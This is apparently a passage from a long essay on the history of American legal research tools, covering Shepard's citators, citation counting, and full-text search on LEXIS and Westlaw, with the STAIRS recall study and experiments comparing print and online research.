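Adair (1955), in *Citation Indexes for Scientific Literature*, gave a sample entry to show scientists how the system worked. William Adair had been executive vice president of the Shepard company for many years. The cases are invented, but the layout is that of the printed volumes in simplified form. The lawyer starts with a case on page 210 of volume 101 of the *Massachusetts Reports*, which a digest or another index has turned up, and finds these lines:

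| Printed line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 101 Mass 210 | The lawyer's own case |
| 112 Mass 65 | A later Massachusetts case cites it |
| e 130 Mass 89 | A later court explained it |
| 165 Mass 210 | Another case cites it |
| d 192 Mass 69 | A later court distinguished it because the facts were different |
| 205 Mass 113 | Another case cites it |
| e 212 Mass 173 | The letter means "explained", but Adair says this court limited the case to certain facts |
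| 221 Mass 210 | Another case cites it |
| a 281 U.S. 63 | The United States Supreme Court affirmed it |
| 35 H.L.R. 76 | An article in the *Harvard Law Review* cites it |

Adair concluded from the "a" that the case was still good law, and wrote that a searcher could see its later history "at a glance". But four of the Massachusetts lines have no letter, so a lawyer still had to read those decisions to learn whether the courts had relied on the case or merely included it in a long string of citations. A 1946 textbook that Ogden quotes warned that a citator was certain to lead to many cases whose citations were casual or "thrown in for good measure".

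The lines with letters needed even more attention. Suppose the case at 101 Mass 210 had freed an injured worker from an agreement she signed under threat, and the court at 212 Mass 173 had limited that rule to threats against the person who signed. The warehouse worker whose manager threatened to fire her husband would then have lost her best authority. Her lawyer could learn this only by reading the later opinion, because one letter cannot show which facts the court had in mind. The limit would have been easy to miss in Adair's sample, because the printed letter doesn't match his explanation. He may have made a slip, but such a slip matters when one letter stands for a court's whole treatment of a case.

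The absence of an "o" did not prove that a case was still good law, either. Linn had refused to call any case overruled unless the later court used the word, because he thought guessing would do more harm than good, and Shepard's followed a similar policy. This policy is defensible because it keeps editors from deciding legal questions. But in 1993 Ogden found that Shepard's still did not mark *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that upheld racial segregation, as overruled, nearly forty years after *Brown v. Board of Education*. The printed volumes also left out unpublished decisions.

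Adair thought citators had one great advantage over indexes because judges themselves determine a list of citations, while an index reflects its compiler's opinion about where a subject belongs. Citators would seem to answer Berring's worry that West's categories had come to look like the law, because a lawyer could move from one case to the next without using a heading. Adair, who had spent much of his career selling Shepard's, said lawyers and judges had told him of important cases won on an authority found only through Shepard's.

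Citators freed lawyers only partly from West's categories. Adair himself told readers to find their first case with a digest or an encyclopedia. The judges whose citations filled the citator's columns had often found their authorities through West's headings, or received them from lawyers who had. From about the 1920s, the citator's publisher also sold "Classified Topical Indexes" that left out headnotes, on the grounds that these were the "personal views of the digest editors", but still arranged the cases under West's topics and key numbers.

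### From overruling precedent to following it

Story had hoped that a list of overruled cases would make courts less bound by precedent. Ogden argues that the citator, which people had welcomed as an invitation to overrule, instead let judges and lawyers follow precedent more closely.

The change in what compilers printed makes this plausible. Greenleaf had collected only cases that later courts had undermined. Justice William O. Douglas compared studying overruled cases to studying disease, which gives a false picture of what is normal. Once compilers listed every later citation, a lawyer could see that courts still relied on most decisions, and could pick the one with the longest and most favorable record. By the late nineteenth century, courts were also paying more attention to precedent, and there were far more precedents to sort through. "Case lawyer" had once been an insult, but by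 1895 an American Bar Association committee used it for a lawyer who won by examining the books thoroughly.

Citators also changed what lawyers meant by thoroughness. A digest user could stop after reading everything under the right key number, but a lawyer with a citator could also look up every later case that cited each good one. Theron Strong, a New York lawyer who began practicing in 1870, described doing both in his 1914 memoir. He collected cases from digests and encyclopedias, used citation tables to find more, and then checked the tables again to see whether later decisions had weakened the cases he meant to rely on. He wrote that a modern lawyer would be "helpless" without such tools.

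Ogden admits that her account of the citator's influence rests on anecdotes, other people's research and her own reflection. The New York decision of 1857 is only one case, and Strong was only one lawyer. Citators may have encouraged the shift towards precedent, but the shift could just as easily have created the demand for citators. Each probably encouraged the other, but that is difficult to show.

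### Why judges began to cite more cases

The best figures on citation counts come from a study of sixteen state supreme courts by Lawrence Friedman and colleagues. The average opinion cited 5.8 cases in 1870–80 and 14.3 in 1960–70, about two and a half times as many. The citator spread during the same century and made extra authorities easy to find, so it may have contributed to the increase, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

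According to Daniels's review of the project, *A Tangled Tale* (1988), the researchers randomly selected eighteen opinions from each court for every fifth year between 1870 and 1970, and ended up with 5,904. They identified the opinions from Shepard's, so they counted citations only in cases the citator listed, and they left out opinions shorter than a page. The first figure comes from three sampled years, or at most 864 opinions. That is enough for a rough national average, but Daniels doubted that the sample could explain differences between individual states.

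Many other changes over the same years may also have led judges to cite more cases. The country had about 2,000 volumes of case reports in 1870 and over 8,000 by 1910, so judges would have had more to cite even without better tools. Some states created lower appeals courts or let their supreme courts choose which appeals to hear. Those supreme courts then wrote fewer and longer opinions, which left more room for citations. The digest was also growing, and lawyers copied from it freely. In 1889 Justice Samuel Miller complained that lawyers would attach between twenty and a hundred cases to one proposition of law. Yet none of the explanations that Friedman's group tried worked well. When supreme courts were grouped by caseload, for example, the amount they cited from 1940 to 1970 varied more within the groups than the average did between them.

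Other studies point to causes that have little to do with research tools. Harvard Library Innovation Lab (2019) compared states by how they keep or replace their judges, using opinions from 1942 to 2010. Compared with states that held nonpartisan elections, the median opinion contained about three more citations where judges were appointed and almost five more where voters decided only whether a sitting judge should stay. These differences are large relative to the total rise of 8.5 that Friedman's group measured, and they arose among judges who had much the same books and databases.

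Harris (1985), in *Ecology and Culture in the Communication of Precedent Among State Supreme Courts*, examined more than 18,000 citations that crossed state lines to see which courts cite each other. Courts with larger stocks of past decisions were cited more. After 1940 the best predictor of citations between two courts was how many people had moved between their states, which Harris took as a sign of shared regional culture. He also found that a research tool had some influence. In the later years, courts were more likely to cite each other if West printed their opinions in the same regional reporter, even though West's regions were fairly arbitrary. This was probably because lawyers and judges owned and consulted the set that covered their own state. The result is about reporters, not citators, but it bears more directly on Ogden's argument than a national average does, because it connects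 a particular set of books to particular citations.

Researchers could test citators in a similar way by checking whether judges in states that Shepard's covered early began to cite more cases before judges elsewhere did. This would be hard, because libraries treated the gummed slips as waste paper and the dates of the company's early coverage are uncertain. Even a clear result would not show why judges added the extra citations. Harris raised the possibility that judges use many of them mainly for display, to support decisions they have already made.

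### How "Shepardize" became a routine

Nobody could reasonably have blamed Greenleaf for missing the later decision, but once lawyers had citators, the same mistake looked careless. Jerry Giesler, a defense lawyer later famous for sex scandal cases, lost an early case because he relied on a decision that a higher court had reversed. The judge called him into chambers, told him to treat it as a useful lesson rather than a humiliation, and said, "Always Shepardize your case." Giesler didn't know what the word meant, but he found out. He swore that he checked every case from then on, and he kept one set of Shepard's at the office and another at home.

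Giesler told this story in a 1960 memoir, so the judge's words may be embellished. His ignorance is believable, though, because law schools did not yet routinely teach legal research. The first modern textbook on the subject, published in 1906, gave citators one paragraph. By 1930 a student could read about them in many books, articles and publishers' leaflets.

The publisher also promoted the verb "shepardize." The word history *shepardize* (2026) reprints a January 1920 advertisement, headed "Mortality Tables of Case and Statutory Law", in which the Frank Shepard Company told lawyers there was "only one short cut to absolute efficiency and accuracy" and urged them to "Shepardize!" The company later registered the word as a trademark and gave its first use as March 1955, thirty-five years after the advertisement. Lawyers were already using the word among themselves by July 1946, when Robert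 Carter, a civil rights lawyer at the NAACP, told a colleague about two helpful Louisiana cases and added that he had "not had an opportunity to shepardize" them.

Carter's letter shows the norm in ordinary practice. He had found his cases but didn't regard them as ready to use, and he could assume that his colleague would understand why. Verification had become a named step that a senior lawyer could assign to a junior one and ask about afterwards. *Black's Law Dictionary* now gives the verb "Shepardize" a second, looser meaning: to check a case's value as precedent by any similar method. Courts have since punished lawyers who skipped this step.

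Shepardizing a case showed a lawyer which later published opinions mentioned it and how the editors had coded them, but not whether the case said what the lawyer claimed. Warren's young lawyer of 1835 read the new opinion before writing in the margin of the old one, but an office boy could paste in Shepard's numbers without reading either opinion.

### From checking cases to ranking scientists

In 1953 Adair read about a symposium at Johns Hopkins on using machines to index medical literature. He wrote to the organizers to suggest Shepard's as a model. Eugene Garfield, who worked on the project, went to a library to look at the volumes and, as he later told it, screamed "Eureka!" According to Slaw's *The History of Citations and Indexes*, one of his early articles was subtitled "Shepardizing the literature of science".

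Garfield made an argument similar to Adair's in a 1955 article in *Science*. A scientific paper may deal with several subjects, terms change over time, and each specialty has its own vocabulary, so a subject index will always miss connections. A reference to an earlier paper links the two whatever words the later author uses. Adair mainly doubted that scientists cited one another enough for the method to be useful. Garfield's company published the *Science Citation Index* in the early 1960s (Ogden gives 1963 and Klemp-Skirvin 1964), after the federal government, which had paid for the original research, turned the project down.

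Garfield wanted above all to help scientists find papers. But Pendlebury, in a history published by the index's present owner, Clarivate, notes that the 1955 article also mentioned the value of seeing how far a paper had been cited. Once the citations were in one place, anybody could count them. Garfield's best-known measure, the journal impact factor, is a simple ratio:

impact factor = citations this year to items the journal published in the previous two years ÷ number of substantive articles and reviews it published in those two years

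If a journal published 100 such articles over two years and authors cited its items from those years 250 times this year, its impact factor is 2.5. Clarivate now describes its citation data as a basis for judging the performance of individuals, institutions, nations and regions.

The formula has no equivalent of Shepard's letters, such as the "o" that marked a citation as counting against the case. Citing an article to refute it raises the journal's score just as much as citing it to build on it. A high count can also give a scientist cognitive authority, in Patrick Wilson's sense, among people who have read none of the citing papers.

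Law schools later took up citation counting too. In *The Most-Cited Legal Scholars Revisited*, Shapiro (2021) ranked legal scholars by citations but warned that people rely too heavily on such counts because they are so convenient. *U.S. News and World Report* had by then proposed "scholarly impact rankings", which he considered flawed and a threat to legal education.

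## Full-text search from 1973, and the gap between what lawyers found and what they thought they had found

West's editors had to read and file a case before a lawyer could find it in the digest, and a citator helped only someone who already had a case to look up. By about 1960 a few people were trying to put the text of the law into a computer and search it directly.

Tapper (1974), in *Legal Information Retrieval by Computer*, recalled that the machines available usually took their input from punched cards, handled only capital letters and had no auxiliary storage. Professor Horty, one of the pioneers, nevertheless proposed loading the full text of Pennsylvania's statutes rather than an index to them, which would have been far easier to manage. Tapper thought this remarkably far-sighted.

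### LEXIS and Westlaw

Lawyers took up computer searching earlier than most other professionals. Zhu (2012), in *Access to Digital Case Law in the United States*, says this was because they had more precedents than they could search by hand and clients who could pay for expensive equipment. LEXIS, which opened in 1973, was the first full-text legal service to succeed commercially. West followed with Westlaw in 1975, at first offering only its editors' headnotes but soon adding the opinions themselves to compete with LEXIS.

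Some bar associations had supported computer research because they hoped it would give a solo lawyer the same power as a large firm, but for a long time it increased large firms' advantage. Both companies sold mainly to large firms and government agencies. In a 1989 American Bar Association survey of firms with 25 or fewer lawyers, about 14 percent had LEXIS, about 14 percent had Westlaw, and 64 percent had no computer research at all. More than 96 percent of American firms were that small. So for roughly its first fifteen years, full-text search changed the work of a wealthy minority, while most law offices kept using books.

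### How a computer finds a case

A full-text system first builds its own index. It records where each word occurs in every opinion, usually leaving out very common words such as "the". Here is part of such an index, for two words in three invented opinions. The numbers give each word's position, counted from the start of the opinion.

| Word | Opinion A | Opinion B | Opinion C |
|---|---|---|---|
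| release | 91 | 212 | none |
| duress | 88, 140 | 905 | none |

The lawyer combines words with Boolean operators. A search for "release AND duress" returns A and B, because each contains both words. OR returns opinions that contain either word, and NOT excludes opinions that contain a given word. Proximity operators use the position numbers. A search for "release" within ten words of "duress" returns only A, because the words are three places apart there and almost seven hundred apart in B.

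Suppose the warehouse worker's lawyer runs this search, looking for cases about people who signed away their claims under threat. The best case is C, in which a brewery foreman told an injured bottler that her brother would lose his job unless she signed the company's paper. The judge held that the paper did not bar her suit, but never used the words "release" or "duress", so the search misses the case.

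A West classifier who read opinion C would have given its headnote the key number for duress under Release, whatever words the judge had chosen. A full-text searcher has to guess those words. The lawyer can add synonyms with OR, or shorten "threatened" to "threat" to also find "threats" and "threatening". Each change also brings in irrelevant opinions, such as those about the release of prisoners, and none of these changes would match the foreman's remark about the brother's place.

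Early in the life of LEXIS, Sprowl wrote in *Computer-Assisted Legal Research* (1976) that the new systems freed researchers from formal indexing but left them "enslaved to a different master", the choice of words in the documents.

### The searcher groups the cases

Librarians call this post-coordinated indexing, because the searcher, not an editor, combines the terms at the time of the search. Each query produces a group of cases that may never have appeared together before and that nobody needs to keep. The search can match only words that are in the text, so a computer could have sorted the baseball cards of Berring's son by ugliness only if somebody had typed in the word "ugly".

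Full-text search let lawyers look for cases about dogs without first deciding whether to look under Sales or Animals. It also moved work from editors to lawyers, who were now responsible for predicting how judges had expressed an idea in opinions the lawyers had not read.

Full-text search also made it harder to know when to stop. A lawyer can read to the end of the entries under a key number, but a full-text search finds only the documents that match one choice of words, and the lawyer can always try other words.

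### Recall and precision

Two measures describe how well a search has done:

recall = relevant documents found ÷ all relevant documents in the collection

precision = relevant documents found ÷ all documents found

Suppose a database holds 20 opinions that would help a lawyer, and a search returns 10 opinions, of which 8 help. Precision is 8 ÷ 10, or 80 percent, and recall is 8 ÷ 20, or 40 percent. If the lawyer broadens the search and gets 60 opinions, of which 16 help, recall rises to 80 percent but precision falls to about 27 percent. Broadening a search usually involves this trade-off.

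The lawyer can work out precision by reading the results. Recall is much harder to measure, because it depends on the 12 helpful opinions that the first search did not return, and nothing on the screen shows that they exist. Somebody has to look for what the searcher missed, which is so expensive in a large collection that hardly anyone had done it properly before David Blair and M. E. Maron.

### The STAIRS study

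*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested STAIRS, a full-text system that IBM sold to companies. The test used just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, that lawyers had gathered to defend a large corporate lawsuit. The collection contained letters, memos, reports and meeting minutes that the lawyers wanted as evidence, and no case law.

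Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, later identified the lawsuit. The City of San Francisco was suing the engineering contractors who had built the Bay Area Rapid Transit system over delays, cost overruns and poor performance, with $237 million at stake. The size of that sum helps explain why anyone paid for the test, which took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

The two principal defense attorneys in the case wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case and had experience with STAIRS turned these into queries and searched until they thought they had a good set. The lawyer who had made the request then read the documents and marked each one vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant. If the set seemed incomplete, the paralegal searched again. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75 percent of the relevant documents to defend the case,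 and a search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied. This usually took several rounds, and some requests went through ten or more revisions.

Blair and Maron then looked for what the searches had missed among documents that almost matched the successful queries. If a query had required four terms, they examined documents that contained only three of them, then only two, and so on. They also added synonyms for the original terms. They could not rely on a random sample of the 40,000 documents, because only about 100 to 200, or a quarter to half of one percent, were relevant to a typical request. When they tried random sampling as a check, it turned up no missed documents.

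Blair and Maron drew random samples from these sets and sent them to the lawyers, who could not tell the samples from their own search results. They estimated how many relevant documents each set contained from the share that the lawyers marked relevant. The count left out relevant documents outside these sets, so, apart from sampling error, the recall figures are upper limits, and true recall was probably lower.

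They calculated results for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Average precision was 79 percent and average recall was 20 percent. At those rates, a lawyer whose request had 150 relevant documents in the collection would retrieve about 38 documents, 30 of them relevant, and miss the other 120 relevant ones.

Only one of the 40 searches reached the 75 percent recall that the lawyers had demanded. The worst search had 2.8 percent recall, even though its precision was 100 percent, meaning every document it returned was relevant.

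The searches also missed many of the documents that the lawyers called vital. *Full Text Retrieval* (Blair, 1986) reports average recall of 48.2 percent for these documents, which was better than overall recall, but the lawyers had said they needed all of them. The figure also leaves out 13 requests for which nobody found a vital document anywhere. If each of those had at least one that everybody missed, average recall would fall to 32.6 percent.

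### Why the searches missed so much

Part of the lawsuit concerned an accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" together with the names involved. But people who had been involved, and might have been to blame, tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". One letter referred to the accident as "the subject of your last letter". The minutes of one meeting began with somebody remarking that they all knew why they were there.

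Other searches failed because of ordinary differences in wording and spelling. Documents about steel quantity listed girders and beams without mentioning quantity. Some writers spelled "gauge" as "guage". Blair and Maron found that different groups of documents referred to one technical subject, "trap correction", by four other names, including "Roman circle method" and "air truck". They spent more than forty hours on this search and stopped only because they ran out of time.

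The size of the collection made this worse. Some single words appeared in more than 10,000 documents, so the searcher had to add another word with AND to get a readable number, and every added word could also remove relevant documents. Blair and Maron illustrated the effect with a little arithmetic. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the searcher will think of one useful word and a 70 percent chance that a relevant document contains it. For a second word, suppose the chances are 50 and 60 percent. The chance that a query combining the two will find a given relevant document is then

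0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126

or about 13 percent. With five words, and every chance set at a generous 70 percent, it falls below 3 percent. The sum treats all these chances as independent, which they aren't, since words about the same subject tend to occur together. It also describes a single query, and the paralegals ran many for each request. The real loss was therefore probably smaller than the arithmetic suggests, but it is still true that adding a word with AND can only remove documents.

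IBM's extra features did not fix the searches. An engineer had spent 18 months building an online thesaurus of related terms, at a cost of about $150,000. According to Blair, it led to no relevant documents that ordinary searching had not already found, because it connected engineering terms, while the lawyers needed different ways of talking about legal issues.

### Why the lawyers were satisfied

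The lawyers were as surprised by the results as anyone. They had been careful, sending many searches back for more work. When Blair and Maron secretly gave them the same documents again weeks later, they never changed their minds about whether a document was relevant.

The lawyers also knew the collection. They and the paralegals had spent a year choosing its documents from a larger set, so they had seen everything in it at least once. Blair thought this made the result more striking, and explained it by the difference between recognizing a text and remembering its wording. The lawyers remembered the gist of a memo, but STAIRS could find it only by its words. Sometimes, during a search, they said they remembered more documents than they had found. They kept searching, and always finished believing they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant documents.

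Blair and Maron tested whether the lawyers were confident because they mistook precision for recall, feeling that a search had succeeded if, say, four out of five documents it returned were useful. The results don't really support this explanation. The lawyers asked for more searching on some requests where the first set was entirely relevant, and they accepted other sets after precision had dropped sharply. Average precision was 85 percent for the searches they accepted at once and 79 percent overall, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

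Blair preferred an explanation from the information scientist Don Swanson, who had written in 1960 about the "fallacy of abundance". In a large collection, almost any reasonable search finds useful material, and finding so much makes it seem that little has been missed. Swanson was writing about scientists in libraries, but his explanation also fits the two lawyers, who had found many good documents on every issue and couldn't tell how many others remained.

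The researchers also tested whether lawyers would find more by searching themselves. They chose five requests at random and had the lawyer repeat the search without the paralegal. Average recall was 15.2 percent, still far below 75 percent. The paralegals had averaged 10.7 percent on the same requests, but with so few searches the difference was not statistically significant.

The city, on the other side of the lawsuit, had trusted the system too. The contractors' lawyers had convinced it that their own side had better control of the documents, and Blair counted this among the reasons the city settled out of court, just before the test. IBM used the same installation to show STAIRS to potential customers, with the same lawyers and paralegals doing the searching, and claimed that its own studies had found recall of 80 to 90 percent. In Patrick Wilson's terms, STAIRS had acquired a great deal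 of cognitive authority before anyone outside IBM had measured what its searches missed.

### Salton's objections

Gerard Salton, a Cornell computer scientist who had done some of the early work on automatic searching, replied the next year in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986). He argued that the result was typical of working systems, and did not offer a different estimate of recall. He said the result even represented "a high order of retrieval effectiveness", because the lawyers had wasted so little time on irrelevant documents.

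Salton's most serious complaint was that Blair and Maron had recommended indexing by people without testing it. They had measured only one full-text system, so he supplied comparisons from two earlier tests. One covered Medlars, the National Library of Medicine's search service, where experts assigned subject headings by hand. The other used a NASA collection of aerospace literature.

| Search | Documents | Recall | Precision |
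|---|---|---|---|
| STAIRS, full text | 40,000 | 20% | 79% |
| Medlars, human indexing, narrow searches | 700,000 | 19% | 80% |
| Medlars, human indexing, average | 700,000 | 58% | 50% |
| Medlars, human indexing, broad searches | 700,000 | 89% | 20% |
| NASA, words in titles and abstracts | 44,000 | 78% | 63% |
| NASA, human indexing | 44,000 | 56% | 74% |

On these figures, STAIRS did about as well as a narrow search in a professionally indexed collection, and the NASA searchers found more by searching for words than by using the indexers' headings. Salton also quoted an estimate that two experienced indexers labeling the same document from the same list may agree on only 30 percent of the terms, which suggests that an index is not a fixed description of what a document is about.

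The comparisons also have problems. The NASA test searched abstracts, which are short and written to state a paper's subject, so it is weak evidence about searching the full text of office letters. Salton attributed the lawyers' demand for high recall to the common-law system, in which lawyers need to find every similar precedent, but these lawyers were looking for evidence about the building of a railway.

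### Blair's replies

Blair and Maron's point-by-point response to Salton circulated among researchers for some years before a journal published it in 1990. When Blair returned to the subject in 1996, he left that argument to the earlier article and explained why the STAIRS result was, if anything, too favorable. The searchers knew the documents, IBM regarded them as model users, and they did no better in the second half of the test than in the first, so they were not still learning. He concluded that 20 percent was close to the best that STAIRS could do.

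Blair also distrusted comparisons between recall figures from different studies. An evaluator who makes little effort to find missed documents will report high recall, because those documents never enter the calculation. "A sloppy evaluator can make an entire career out of bad recall estimations," he wrote. He had already applied this point to earlier research in his 1986 article, citing Swanson's arguments that the Medlars test's measurement of recall was biased and that another well-known test might have missed about 90 percent of the relevant documents.

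This is a good reason to doubt the high recall figures in Salton's table, but it does little to support the case for human indexing. If Medlars searches found less than the test reported, a professionally indexed collection also performed worse than people thought, and STAIRS looks more ordinary. On that point Salton's objection still holds. In 1996 Blair acknowledged that he and Maron had never compared STAIRS with an indexed system, and offered only the opinion that such systems would probably not have done much worse.

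He also became less critical of full-text search. In the late 1970s, typing documents into the computer cost $26 each, or more than a million dollars for this collection. By 1996 most documents were created on computers, and he accepted that simple full-text search was arguably better than nothing. For important work, he still wanted some added structure. For example, the complaint against the contractors had listed 13 issues, and each document concerned only one, so labeling documents by issue would have divided the collection into 13 much smaller ones.

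Blair and Maron also argued that recall falls in large full-text databases, while Salton thought size mattered less than the kind of question and the variety of subjects in the collection. Sormunen (2000), in *A Method for Measuring Wide Range Performance of Boolean Queries*, later tested this with Finnish newspaper articles and found support for Blair and Maron's view. The hardest articles to find were those that only implied an important idea, like the minutes that never mentioned the accident.

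The dispute doesn't remove the gap between what the lawyers found and what they believed they had found. The evidence comes from only two lawyers, two paralegals and one lawsuit, but 39 of the 40 searches found less than 75 percent of the relevant documents, and a lawyer who knew the case had approved each of those results.

### From office memos to case law

The 20 percent figure from the STAIRS study does not necessarily apply to lawyers searching for cases on LEXIS. Judges spell better than engineers writing memos, and they have no reason to use euphemisms for an accident. They also share a professional vocabulary, partly because the opinions they cite use the same words. Critics of the study argued on these grounds that searches of case law would do better. A lawyer researching a point of law can also recover from a bad search because one good case, unlike most office memos, leads to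 others through its citations, its headnotes or a citator.

The lawyer's needs differ as well. One binding decision may settle a question, and the fiftieth case that says the same thing adds little, so low recall may do no harm. But it may do a great deal of harm if the search misses the case that binds the judge.

Daniel Dabney, who would defend West's key numbers twenty years later, brought the problem to law librarians in *The Curse of Thamus* (1986). The paper reviewed the research on full-text searching, considered its implications for legal databases, and concluded that the systems then available could be improved. Its title refers to a story in Plato's *Phaedrus*, part of which is reprinted in the blog post *Socrates' objections to writing* (2007). The god Theuth shows his invention, writing, to King Thamus, who objects that readers will have "the show of wisdom without the reality".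 Similarly, the two STAIRS lawyers had many relevant documents but mistakenly believed they had nearly all of them.

The article started a lively argument in *Law Library Journal*, and *Disk and Dat*, a survey of legal databases, lists a reply by Jo McDermott from the same year. Some readers later remembered the article as an experiment. Betsy McKenzie, who taught it in an advanced legal research class, described it in a comment on the blog post as a test Dabney had run himself, and the details she gave match the STAIRS study. Even Blair called it the most prominent study to confirm his findings, and wrote that Dabney had found the same poor results with case law. But the article was a review of other people's experiments, so it couldn't independently confirm them. It could still give good reasons to expect the same trouble elsewhere, and the story of the brewery foreman shows how that trouble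 could arise.

Blair's other evidence about case law came from Westlaw. He reported, citing a personal communication, that the company's internal studies had also found low recall and had helped persuade it to add descriptive information to its full-text search. Blair and Maron had already mentioned in 1985 that Westlaw was beginning to add index terms assigned by people. The chronology is a little odd, since Westlaw had opened in 1975 with only headnotes and added the full opinions later. Perhaps the studies persuaded the company to make more use of editorial work it already owned. Either way, Westlaw's publisher had a century of headnotes and key numbers to sell, so it had good reason to welcome evidence that searching for words was not enough.

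## What online research did to the sources lawyers use: experiments and citation counts

The STAIRS study measured what full-text searchers missed. By the 1990s law librarians were also asking whether lawyers who searched by word would rely on different law. Berring was sure they would, and he argued in his 1994 article that the order West's digest had given American law was collapsing and that lawyers would soon stop seeing the law through the digest's categories.

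Berring gave two causes, the first of which was the volume of cases. West estimated that its printed reporters were adding about 60,000 cases a year and that perhaps 40,000 more appeared only electronically. Each side in a dispute could now find "bunches of relevant cases", so a single precedent counted for less. The second cause was LEXIS and Westlaw, which let lawyers group cases in any way that a word search allowed. Both companies gave every student at an accredited law school a free password that worked from home at any hour. The librarian Charles Ten Brink compared colleagues who still recommended books to people urging vegetables on diners at a buffet where the LEXIS and Westlaw representatives were offering Big Macs and Twinkies.

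In 1994 this was mostly a prediction. Berring conceded that few researchers were good at Boolean searching, and in 2000 he wrote that technology had changed the form of legal information but that "the functional basis of legal sources remains the same". Still, the claim proved fairly accurate as a description of how lawyers search. In Custer's Kansas survey, 59 of the 101 lawyers who answered a question about online research said they searched the full text frequently, and another 30 said they did occasionally. But 35 of the 56 who still used the digest read and used West's headnotes.

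Whether lawyers also began to think differently is much harder to establish.

### Kuh's two predictions

Kuh (2008), in *Electronically Manufactured Law*, tried to predict the effects of the move from digests to online research by comparing the two kinds of search step by step. Before reading a case, a lawyer using the digest learns its subject, the principle West indexed it under, and a short summary of what it says on that principle. A lawyer searching online usually sees only a snippet of the opinion around the search terms.

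Checking a case that turned out to be irrelevant also wasted less time online. A researcher could scan extracts from twenty cases on one page of results in about three minutes. To look at twenty cases in print, a researcher had to find the volumes, pull them from the shelves and turn to the right pages. If a summary or snippet suggests a 10 percent chance that a case is relevant, a print researcher may well leave it on the shelf, while an online researcher will probably click on it.

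Kuh made two predictions based on these differences and on findings from cognitive psychology about how labels and categories affect what people understand from a text. Lawyers would choose more varied legal theories for the same facts, which Kuh called "diversity in framing". They would also press more weak cases and arguments, which Kuh called "tilting at windmills".

If the first prediction is right, two lawyers who searched a database by keyword for the injured warehouse worker's case might come back with different theories, one about contracts signed under threat and the other about employers who retaliate against a worker's family. With the digest, both would probably arrive at duress under Release. Judges mostly choose among the theories that lawyers offer them, so Kuh thought more variety could give them more ways to decide a case.

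### Students with digests and students with search boxes

Lee Peoples had already published one of the few experiments on the subject, *The Death of the Digest and the Pitfalls of Electronic Research* (2005). Twenty-eight students in an advanced legal research course answered questions with three tools, in varying orders: print digests, Boolean searches, and KeySearch, a Westlaw feature meant to bring the digest's subject structure to online searching. Each question had one correct answer, a particular federal trial court decision.

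*Accessing Law* (Krieger and Kuh, 2014) reprints two of the questions. A "rule" question asked whether a state can ban symbols that some citizens find offensive from license plates. A "fact" question described a briefcase of rare coins stolen from a hotel's safe deposit box and asked for an Indiana federal case with similar facts. The students did slightly better on fact questions with the digest and slightly better on rule questions with Boolean searches. Many commentators had predicted the opposite, that word searching would be good for facts and bad for abstract rules.

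The differences were small, and a hunt for one known case isn't much like most legal research. The clearest result was that Peoples's students trusted word searching too much. According to Kuh's summary, they felt sure of their answers sooner when they searched by word, and most ranked the print digest at or near the bottom for effectiveness, yet overall they found more correct answers in print. The two STAIRS lawyers had made a similar mistake, but with office memos rather than case law.

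Krieger and Kuh were more interested in how people search than in whether they find the right case. In the 2010–11 academic year they gave twenty second- and third-year students at Hofstra University's law school a problem about a woman in New York who has just renewed her lease when she learns that her new neighbor is a convicted rapist. She is frightened and wants to know her options. Ten students could use only books, and the other ten only LEXIS and Westlaw. They had eighty minutes and were asked to think aloud. The researchers recorded the sessions, coded the transcripts separately, and met to settle their disagreements.

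They chose a problem that no single case would resolve. The closest case was *Knudsen v. Lax* (2007), in which a family with young children moved out after a serious sex offender moved in next door. The court held that the landlord had no power to evict the offender but had broken the lease's promise that the family would have quiet enjoyment of their home.

The two groups worked very differently:

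| What the students did | Ten with books | Ten online |
|---|---|---|
| Searches in total | 52 | 158 |
| Searches built on a legal concept | 32 (62%) | 34 (22%) |
| Searches built on the facts | 5 (10%) | 101 (64%) |
| Searches aimed at a particular source | 15 (29%) | 23 (15%) |
| Cases opened | 3 (2% of sources) | 98 (60%) |
| Statutes or regulations opened | 15 (10%) | 29 (18%) |
| Secondary sources opened | 131 (88%) | 36 (22%) |
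| Times they browsed an index or table of contents | 26 | 6 |

One student researching online half remembered the right doctrine, the warranty of habitability, which requires landlords to keep homes fit to live in. But she remembered the word as "habituality". In about seven minutes, she searched for that word near "warranty", then combinations of "lease", "cancel", "tenant", "fear", "rapist", "felon" and "evict". An index of landlord and tenant law would probably have given her the correct word.

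These results support the common observation that online researchers start from facts and go straight to cases, but there are reasons to discount the size of the gap somewhat. Students working in a library need some kind of finding aid before they can start reading cases in a reporter. The definition of browsing also favored books, because it included using indexes and tables of contents but not scanning a list of search results. The researchers also did not assign students to the two groups at random. They required some experience with print research for the book group, then tried to keep the groups' grades roughly balanced.

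Even so, the print students were not experts. "I wish I was a better book researcher," one of them said, explaining that she would then know how to Shepardize. Nearly half of the print group said they would rather search electronically, and nobody in the online group asked for a book. Ten experienced print researchers with more time might have opened more than three cases between them.

Kuh had predicted that lawyers' theories would become more varied. Krieger and Kuh did not test this directly, but their figures show that the online students searched more areas of law than the print students. The print group ran 32 searches built on legal concepts, 27 on landlord and tenant law and five on the rules for sex offenders. The online group ran 34, which also covered contract, negligence and constitutional law.

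Little of this variety remained in the students' conclusions. All ten print students and seven of the ten online students mentioned landlord and tenant law, while three print students and five online students mentioned negligence. Together, the print students mentioned all five areas of law that the researchers had coded, and the online students mentioned four. With groups this small, a single student can change the comparison, but these figures don't show that searching online led to more varied conclusions.

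Krieger and Kuh did not grade the answers, since reasonable lawyers could have approached the problem in several ways, but they noticed some clear misreadings. One online student cited *Knudsen* for the view that the landlord had a good case for evicting the neighbor, although the court had held that the landlord could not evict.

### Do lawyers and judges find the same cases?

If the digest led everyone to the same few cases, lawyers and judges should have agreed more about which cases mattered when they all used it. Kirschenfeld and Chew (2021) tested this in *Citation Stickiness, Computer-Assisted Legal Research, and the Universe of Thinkable Thoughts*. They called a citation "sticky" if the case appeared in at least one side's brief and in the court's opinion.

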